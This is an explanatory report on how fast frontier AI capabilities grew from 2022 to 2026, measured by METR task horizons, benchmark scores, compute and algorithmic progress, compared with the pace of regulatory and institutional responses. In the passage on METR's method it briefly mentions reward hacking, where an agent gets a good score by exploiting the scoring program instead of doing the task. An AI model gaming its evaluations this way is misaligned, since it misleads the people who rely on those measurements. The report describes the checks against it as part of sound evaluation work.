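# AI capability growth and the safety and governance response, 2022 to 2026

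## What it means for AI to outrun the response

On 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free online chatbot. It ran on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Companies have released many stronger models since. Over the same period, governments founded institutes to test AI systems, the European Union passed a law on AI, AI companies published their own safety policies, and researchers worked on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Dates and growth rates can help show whether AI improved faster than these institutions could respond. But people who say that AI "outran" its governance mean several different things, and one can be true while another is false.

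ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 brought AI systems of this kind to a much larger audience, and after that winter no government could plausibly say that it had never heard of them. The capability and some of the response came earlier. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, GPT-3, by 2020, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing cost at least $4.6 million. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021. Counting from ChatGPT's launch makes institutions look somewhat faster than counting from GPT-3, which would add two years or more to every delay. It also leaves out the time already spent on any measure then in draft.

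The models at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. As the frontier advances, earlier levels of capability become cheaper to reach. Two years after GPT-3, according to Bernardi and colleagues, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3 needed. An institution can therefore keep up with the leading companies and still fall behind as the capabilities those companies had two years earlier spread to others.

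### The stages of a response

First, someone in a position to act has to notice the change and decide to do something about it. A text, budget or mandate then has to be adopted, and any duties it creates have to take effect. After that, an authority enforces them by checking compliance and penalising breaches. Finally, the measure either works as intended or does not.

These stages can be years apart. In a hypothetical case, a parliament adopts a statute 18 months after the event that prompted it, the statute's duties apply from month 24, and the regulator first fines a company in month 36. The response lag, meaning the time from a stated starting event to a stated stage of the response, is 18, 24 or 36 months depending on the stage chosen. The parliament's defenders can accurately cite 18 months and its critics 36, so a lag figure means very little unless it specifies both the starting event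 and the stage.

The chain of stages fits legislation best. A company can decide on a safety policy and adopt it in the same week, but enforcement is doubtful because the company has to enforce the policy on itself. A government testing institute may have no duties to impose on anyone, and its first test of a model is the closest equivalent to a date of application. For research, almost everything depends on the last stage.

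*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes a minimum standard for what counts as a response. A response is substantive if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The paper concerns robots and other machines that act in the physical world, but the test can be applied to AI more broadly. It is probably too strict for voluntary measures, since a company can hold back a dangerous model without changing anyone's obligations, but it prevents a summit declaration from counting as a response by itself.

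### Late, falling behind, or not enough

The timing claim is that responses came late: the measure took effect after the capability or the harm that it addressed had already arrived.

The rate claim is that each new response trailed the technology by more than the one before. This is different from always being late, since an institution can respond late every time and still be catching up.

The sufficiency claim is that responses did not cover the risk even once they were in place. Comparing dates cannot settle this claim, because it depends on what the responses apply to and whether they work.

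Suppose software that can imitate a voice from a short recording goes on sale in two countries in the same month, and criminals begin to phone people in the voices of their children. The first country's regulator takes 18 months to make banks call customers back on a registered number before any large transfer. Thousands of people lose money in the meantime, so the timing claim holds. But every bank complies with the rule, and the call-back works equally well against a crude imitation and a perfect one. Losses fall to almost nothing, so the sufficiency claim fails.

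In the second country, the regulator acts within three months, before most criminals have bought the software, and orders banks to install a program that detects imitated voices. But the program recognises only that year's imitations, and the order leaves out payment apps, which the criminals target next. The response is prompt but inadequate, so the timing claim fails and the sufficiency claim holds. Liu makes the same point about reporting rules: a sector may respond quickly to the deployments it can see and still lag badly if those are a small share of the total.

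Assessing the rate claim requires a second example. Suppose imitation of live video arrives a few years later, just as abruptly, and the slow regulator takes six months to extend its rule. The regulator is late again, but the delay is a third as long as before.

### The pacing problem

Scholars of technology law described the pacing problem well before ChatGPT. It is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) divides the problem into two parts: many laws are based on a static view of the world, and the institutions that could revise them are slowing down.

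Their example of a static law is the 1990 amendment to the US Clean Air Act. Congress set graduated duties for states with too much ozone in their air and tied those duties to the ozone standard at the time, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the graduated duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and repair followed. An AI rule that depends on a fixed figure, such as an amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), runs the same risk.

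Legislatures are slow because they can deal with only a few issues in a session and often need a crisis to make them act. US agencies have to produce more and more analysis for their rules to survive in court, a burden lawyers call ossification. Courts follow precedent by design, and cases take years. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled on alleged anticompetitive conduct by Microsoft that was by then six years old, and the judges remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

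The pacing problem is a good hypothesis about AI, but the evidence is too weak to assume it is true. Marchant and colleagues quantify technical change, citing for instance a 100,000-fold fall in the cost of DNA sequencing within a decade. For legal change they rely on cases, which they describe as anecdotal, and they concede that scholars dispute the extent and causes of ossification. They give no measured rate of legal change to compare with the rate of technical change. Cases can also be a skewed sample, because famous failures are easier to collect than statutes that worked without attracting attention.

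In one of the cases, the law lagged behind the science for most of 38 years by being too strict. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in humans or animals. Legislators thought carcinogens were rare. Research soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, but the courts refused to let regulators exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not change the law until 1996.

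### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty lies partly in slow institutions and partly in how late the harms of a technology become known. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a young technology is easy to control, but that nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

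*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the Collingridge dilemma, explains why early knowledge of a technology's effects is so poor. New technologies are still changing, and their effects show only once people have built them into products, deployed them at scale and fitted them into social and economic life. A parliament that could legislate overnight would have solved the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because it would still lack this knowledge.

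The shortest possible lag is therefore not the ideal one. Marchant and colleagues quote a RAND Corporation analysis that said governments could either speed up and risk ill-considered action, or keep their old pace and matter less. Acting early on AI often removes good uses along with bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing a model's knowledge of virology, which might frustrate a would-be bioterrorist but would also hinder students and disease researchers. Cybersecurity is harder still, because the skill of finding weaknesses in a program helps both attackers and defenders. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a later essay on the same theme, notes that it is difficult to tell which of them gains more, so either a release or a restriction can do net harm.

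Collingridge responded to the dilemma by advising people to make decisions they can correct later: keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate error, and stop any one of them from becoming too entrenched to change. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with the rest of his argument. His advice matters for judging the speed of a response because a provisional rule with a review date is easier to correct than a permanent rule adopted just as quickly. The date an institution first revises a rule may therefore be as informative about the institution as the date it adopted the rule.

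### Adaptive capacity

Climate and ecology researchers, who have long studied how communities cope with changing conditions, call the ability to make such corrections in time adaptive capacity. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines it as the ability of institutions, people and other organisms to adjust to possible damage, take up opportunities or respond to consequences. The *adaptive capacity* entry from IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, includes a second sense from ecology, which is resilience to shocks that nobody could predict.

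*Adaptation, adaptive capacity and vulnerability* (Smit and Wandel, 2006) describes a community as more vulnerable the more exposed and sensitive it is to a hazard, and less vulnerable the more capacity it has to adapt. Adaptations, such as a new crop or a flood plan, are that capacity put to use. The community can cope and recover within a range of conditions called the coping range. Better technology or institutions can widen this range, but it can also shrink. For example, a farming district may get through two dry years with little harm by drawing on its stores, but a third year, no drier than the others, may be more than it can take. If the same is true of regulators, a single AI incident is a weaker test of their capacity than several in quick succession.

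Outsiders can observe a society's adaptations but have to infer its capacity to adapt, so the record alone may not show why a government did nothing. It may have been unable to act, or it may have considered the problem and declined. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to curb smoking after its dangers were widely understood, a delay that ignorance cannot explain. Smit and Wandel warn that the sources of adaptive capacity differ so much from place to place that researchers have no agreed general model of them, which is a reason to distrust any single score for "society".

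Bernardi and colleagues brought these ideas to AI. They separate measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who gets them from adaptation, which reduces the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for instance by keeping staff names and addresses out of reach.
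- Defence makes the attempt fail, through training or through limits on who can open sensitive files.
- Remedy reduces the damage after a successful theft, say because some of the stolen documents were decoys.

To keep adapting, a society has to repeatedly identify and assess risks and possible responses, put the suitable responses into practice, and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to do this. They expect AI to strain that capacity more than climate change does, because the technology advances quickly, its possible effects are large, and the path from a model to a harm is often indirect. Problems may arrive faster than society can put solutions in place, and even short delays are worst when the damage is irreversible.

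This definition of adaptation is too narrow for the question about AI and its institutions, because it excludes laws and company policies that restrict the models themselves. In a broader sense that includes such restrictions, adaptive capacity is a society's or institution's ability to notice change, adjust to it and limit the harm in time.

The IPCC defines the climate adaptation gap as the difference between the adaptation people have carried out and a goal that society has set, so the gap can't be measured without a goal. Likewise, calling the response to AI insufficient requires saying what level of risk would have been acceptable.

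### Converting a lag into doublings

Timing and rate allow some arithmetic. If a quantity doubles every $T$ months, then during a lag of $L$ months it goes through $L/T$ doublings and grows by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}.$$

This applies, for example, to the task horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate (usually 50%). Suppose the horizon is 15 minutes when the clock starts and doubles every six months. The invented statute above then fares as follows.

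| Stage | Lag | Doublings | Growth | Task horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 18 months | 3 | 8-fold | 2 hours |
| Application | 24 months | 4 | 16-fold | 4 hours |
| First fine | 36 months | 6 | 64-fold | 16 hours |

A modest disagreement about the doubling time $T$ leads to a large disagreement about how far behind the law is. If $T$ is four months, the 36 months to the first fine contain nine doublings, and growth is 512-fold instead of 64-fold. If $T$ changes during the lag, the total number of doublings is the sum of those in each period.

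The rate claim depends on how $L/T$ changes from one response to the next. Suppose an early measure took 24 months while capability doubled every eight months, and a later one took 16 months while capability doubled every four. The institutions took a third less time, but the gap widened from three doublings to four. The ratio is the right measure here because absolute differences would make the claim true by construction. With any fixed lag behind an exponential trend, the difference in hours keeps growing even if the lag in doublings stays the same.

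The formula works only for quantities that can keep doubling. A test score that stops at 100% cannot, so scores need other treatment.

Above all, danger does not necessarily double when the task horizon does. If a harmful project would take an expert three weeks, a rise in the horizon from 15 to 30 minutes may make no difference, while one later doubling may let a model complete a step the project depends on. The horizon also describes only the start of the path that Bernardi and colleagues trace from the development of a capability through its diffusion and use to an initial harm and its wider impact. A model might write far more convincing deceptive emails than its predecessor but do no extra damage to a company whose staff need a colleague's approval to open sensitive files. Danger can also grow without any advance at the frontier, if an existing capability becomes cheap enough for people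 who could not afford it the year before.

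## How fast task horizons and test scores grew

People most often use the task horizon to count doublings of AI capability. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and applied it to models going back to 2019.

### How METR measures a task horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to finish them as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time assigned to most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where reliable human times are missing, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*,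 released in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it use tools and work in many steps. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task, and a program scores the results. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which is getting a good score by exploiting the scoring program rather than doing the task.

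Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way of writing it is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success drops with length. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which $P(t)$ is 0.8, which works out as $h/4^{1/\beta}$. For a model with a two-hour horizon and $\beta = 1$, the curve predicts 80% success on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

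The horizon describes how difficult a task is rather than how long an agent takes, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. It also averages very uneven results. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

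### From minutes to more than 16 hours

According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the model behind the original ChatGPT could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. The table shows some later models. OpenAI makes the GPT and o1 models, and its American competitor Anthropic makes the Claude models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Value as of |
|---|---|---|---|
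| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | April 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | March 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | May 2026 |

The last column matters because on 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in the regularisation of its curves, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The January values in the table predate the correction, and Lee's list from April gives GPT-5 about three hours.

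A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The choice of tasks made a bigger difference. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite and more than 50% longer on the enlarged suite.

By early 2026, METR was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated human times above eight hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon therefore runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR researcher David Rein warned that "when we say the measurement is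 extremely noisy, we really mean it". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the last row of the table gives only a lower bound.

The average growth rate is known much more precisely than the newest model's horizon. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, or 7.7 doublings at one every four and a half months. The doubling time would be a little over five months if Opus 4.6's true horizon were at the bottom of its interval, and about three and a half if it were at the top. This range is fairly narrow because the twelvefold uncertainty about Opus 4.6 is spread over so many doublings. The uncertainty matters much more when judging whether progress sped up in the last six months.

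### How long a doubling takes

Published doubling times for task horizons range from about three to seven months, and most of the difference comes from which models each estimate covers. METR's original estimate, in March 2025, was seven months for models released since 2019. Its January 2026 release gave three figures, each for a different starting year.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
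|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019, January 2026 release | 196 days (6.5 months) | 3.6-fold |
| Models since 2023, same release | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7-fold |
| Models since 2024, same release | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
| 80% horizons, UK AI Security Institute's reading of METR's data, May 2026 | 4.2 months | 7-fold |
| Frontier models, METR's update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

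The first three rows use the same release, so they are comparable, and they show that the horizon grew faster in the later years. How much faster is less certain. The 89-day figure is not a settled rate, because it covers the shortest period and relies on the newest models, whose values METR later revised downwards. The figure for models since 2023 most closely matches the period since ChatGPT, and it agrees well with the rough calculation from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6.

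The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its reading in an article on AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The 4.2-month doubling time is for METR's suite, which mixes cybersecurity with other software work, so it does not describe cyber tasks alone. It supports METR's statement that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends.

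Fitting an exponential curve is also a modelling choice. METR compared it with a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted models up to March 2025 much better than either. METR rejects a logistic trend, in which growth eventually levels off, because the data show no slowdown yet. But the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so the good fit is no evidence that growth will continue.

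### The update of 20 November 2026

METR responded to the ceiling by building a new suite with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, along with more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. It came out two weeks after METR's heavily redacted study of AI-assisted research inside Anthropic, described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

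The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon grew from about 12 hours in February to 40 in September, when OpenAI began to release Astra. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. Both horizon estimates are too uncertain to distinguish a doubling time of 3.6 months from one of four.

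Cotra follows the data closely, but the pace of growth still surprised her. In January 2026, her median forecast for the task horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, a working week. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she expected more than 100 hours.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, which its researchers then scored, and to score philosophical arguments, which the models did less well than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up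 from "clearly below the bar" a year before, but Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar.

The two statements in Newsroom America are compatible if a design can be passable without being one that METR would want to use. Faisal's version is harder to reconcile with "borderline above". The best designs were marginal on any of these readings, although Newsroom America's account also implies that they had improved over the year. Grades that experts dispute can't be converted into a doubling time the way hours can, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

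Cotra also points out that few tasks are intrinsically a year long. A software project of many months is mostly a collection of shorter jobs that a team can divide up, unlike debugging a single fault. If AI agents could divide projects as well as teams do, a model with an 80-hour horizon might manage projects of almost any size, and further doublings of the horizon would mean little. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because somebody has to understand the whole project well enough to split it.

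### Other test scores

METR's suite covers a narrow range of work, so it helps to compare its trend with results from other tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score. On this index, the best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). The top score rose by about 16 points in the first 21 months and 25 in the next 21.

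The gains have been steady since then. Epoch measures a gain of about 14 points a year since late 2024, while an OpenAI version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

Index points have no natural meaning, but they can be roughly converted into doublings of the task horizon. Among the models that METR had tested, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points is one every 3.7 months. The match with METR's figures supports them, but it is only partly independent evidence because the conversion is based on METR's data. Scores on a broader collection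 of tests kept rising at a pace consistent with METR's trend, including after METR's old suite had reached its ceiling.

Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so the useful measure is how long it takes the best models to get close to a perfect score. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that leading systems answered about 5% of them correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October. Over the same months, the best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take mathematicians hours or days, rose from about 10% to 25%.

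Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, came out in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. METR's suite lasted about as long. METR introduced the horizon in March 2025 and, despite adding longer tasks in between, posted its warning about values above 16 hours in May 2026.

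These lifetimes are an imperfect measure of how fast models improved. If all the problems in a test are about equally hard, a modest improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them, while scores rise more gradually on a test with a wide mix of difficulties. Tests also contain errors, and a model can't earn full marks where the official answer is wrong. Epoch's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Short lifetimes still matter for institutions, because a rule tied to one test could become outdated, as the Clean Air Act's ozone duties did.

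### How much the tasks resemble real work

The tests described so far, apart from METR's judgment tasks, have answers that someone can check, but much of what people do at work doesn't. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of this, the horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks must be scorable by a program, which leaves little room for open-ended work. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone and rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and very few tasks punish a mistake severely. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

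METR concedes much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It compares its contractors to new hires, who lack the background knowledge of people already on a project, so a two-hour task in the suite may take an experienced insider far less time. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of different lengths, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

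These objections are much stronger against the level of the horizon than against its growth rate. If the horizon on real work were a tenth of the horizon on METR's tasks for every model, old or new, it would double just as fast and trail by 3.3 doublings, which is a year at 3.6 months each.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 reanalysis by the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler, supports the same conclusion. It carried the uncertainty in the human task times through to the final results. METR treats these times as exact. It also ignores failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either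 direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time, though. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and the public data can't rule this out. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's figure.

Critics worry more that the trend on METR's tasks overstates the trend in real work. AI companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. If this training raises performance on checkable tasks like METR's faster than on other work, the gap between the two will grow with each new model. Testing this requires records of how agents perform on tasks that people actually needed done.

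### Records from inside the AI companies

OpenAI and Google published such records in the autumn of 2026, and Naam based his argument on them. He calculates that agents could handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward to account for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Converting scores on the Epoch index into METR horizons gives estimates of roughly six hours, 41 times the Google figure, and nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

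Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. Naam cites an estimate that METR's newcomers may need up to ten times as long as an expert in the particular field. If the full factor of ten applied here, messier tasks and other differences would account for the remaining factor of about three or four.

Naam's second claim, which matters more for the speed of progress, is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend predicts, so the gap between the two is widening. If he is right, the discount for real work isn't constant, and the defence of the growth rate fails.

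But an 80% horizon can fall sharply when tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a broken tool or an unclear request. If 15% of tasks fail this way for the earlier model with a two-hour horizon and $\beta = 1$, its 50% horizon drops from two hours to 84 minutes, and its 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to seven and a half. The 80% horizon drops by a larger proportion because an 80% success rate allows only 20% of tasks to fail, and the unrelated failures already account for 15%. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this problem, but the result depends heavily on how many such failures he assumes.

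OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) shows more change at lower success rates. The estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's curve can turn these four numbers into rough horizons. Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, a little slower than METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, so the same data can support either a fast trend or a nearly flat one, depending on the success rate. The 80% values are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks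 much shorter than any in the table, but they are consistent with Naam's claim that reliability on short tasks improved slowly.

One weakness of OpenAI's numbers is that the company estimated the success rates itself, from its own staff's use of its own products. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand to agents. Researchers may have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, which would inflate the trend, or started to delegate harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

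Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% that involved launching a training run, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from the same report, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single time horizon for "research" therefore depends on the mix of tasks in a given month, which may partly explain why Naam's two companies differ.

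METR's doubling time of about four months is a reliable measure for comparing the timing of institutions' responses with AI progress on software tasks with checkable answers. It is less reliable for other work, where the record covers only a few months at a few companies and the trend depends on the success rate a user needs. A constant 33-fold gap would put real research work about five doublings behind the benchmarks, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, the delay is getting longer.

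## What drove the growth: computing power, better methods and AI-assisted research

AI companies made their models more capable by using more computation to train them, by finding better training methods and, more recently, by having AI do part of the research. Outsiders can see the growth in computation much more easily than the other two causes, because a large cluster of chips needs a building and a power supply. A better training method may exist only in a company's code, and only the company knows how much work its own models do for it.

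### Training compute

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. Bigger models trained on more text usually predict better but need more computation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 24 times as much. Training computation therefore grew fourfold per year between the two releases, a little below the fivefold annual growth that Epoch finds for the largest language models since 2020.

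Most of this growth came from larger clusters of faster chips. Outside estimates put GPT-4's cluster at about 25,000 Nvidia chips, while xAI reported using a cluster of 200,000 newer ones for Grok 4. Power demand rose more slowly than compute because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt and companies ran training longer. According to Epoch, the power needed for the largest training runs roughly doubled each year. Clusters of this size are hard to hide, which is one reason lawmakers have written compute thresholds into AI laws.

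In 2025 training compute became a worse guide to capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but probably took less compute to train, as Epoch explained in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025). Most of the compute for GPT-4.5, a very large model, went into pretraining. OpenAI then found that it could gain more by giving a smaller model extra training after pretraining. The tasks and experiments for this later stage take time to prepare, so OpenAI could not quickly expand it to use as much compute as GPT-4.5 had. A rule based on training compute alone would probably have ranked GPT-4.5 as more dangerous than GPT-5.

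Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. This is hard to check because no comparable public estimates exist for the leading closed models of 2026.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance developers get from a given amount of training compute. If a new method needs a third of the compute to match last year's model, efficiency has tripled. Multiplying this gain by the growth in training compute gives the growth in "effective compute".

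Estimates of the efficiency gain from better methods range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. The lower figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computing power needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reached the higher figure by measuring how quickly the computing power needed to match an earlier model's benchmark results fell.

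The estimates differ largely because text prediction mainly reflects improvements in pretraining, whereas benchmark scores also rise with better data and later training. A developer who is catching up can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, without paying again for the work that went into the larger model. The high estimate is therefore more relevant to how fast capabilities spread to companies with small budgets than to how fast the frontier moves.

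How much a limit on compute could slow growth depends on which estimate is more accurate. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold under the low estimate and 300-fold under the high one. Counted in doublings, extra compute accounts for 59% of the growth under the low estimate and 28% under the high one. Freezing training compute would directly remove that share, and slower experiments might also delay the discovery of better methods.

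### Training after pretraining

The later training that helped GPT-5 is largely reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, so the model gradually gets better at breaking a problem into parts, noticing mistakes and trying another approach. OpenAI's o1 was an early product trained this way.

Such models also use extra computation on each task. They may write pages of working before they answer, or make several attempts and choose among them. A company can improve its results this way without retraining the model, but it pays for the extra computation with every answer. A threshold for training compute doesn't cover this computation.

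Reinforcement learning started from a small base, which allowed unusually fast growth. If it takes 1% of a training budget, a company can increase spending on it tenfold by raising the total budget 9%. Once it takes half the budget, another tenfold increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large. This is why the forum article *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in task horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of compute spending. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet, though another source of progress may have taken over from reinforcement learning.

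OpenAI's data point to one candidate. In November 2026, the company published measurements of its base models, which are models as they stand after pretraining. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare base models by their log-perplexity on text held back from training. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th piece of text that actually comes next, its log-perplexity over $N$ pieces is

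$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.82 means that the model gives the correct next piece a typical probability of 44%, and a score of 0.76 means 47%.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. The task horizon doubled about six times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is a lot of progress without a much better base model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2.

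The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the flat period is partly a measurement artefact. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into them. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, which would hide some improvement. The change in tokens can't explain a flat stretch among later models that all use the new ones, but OpenAI also concedes that it had little text kept out of training to test on.

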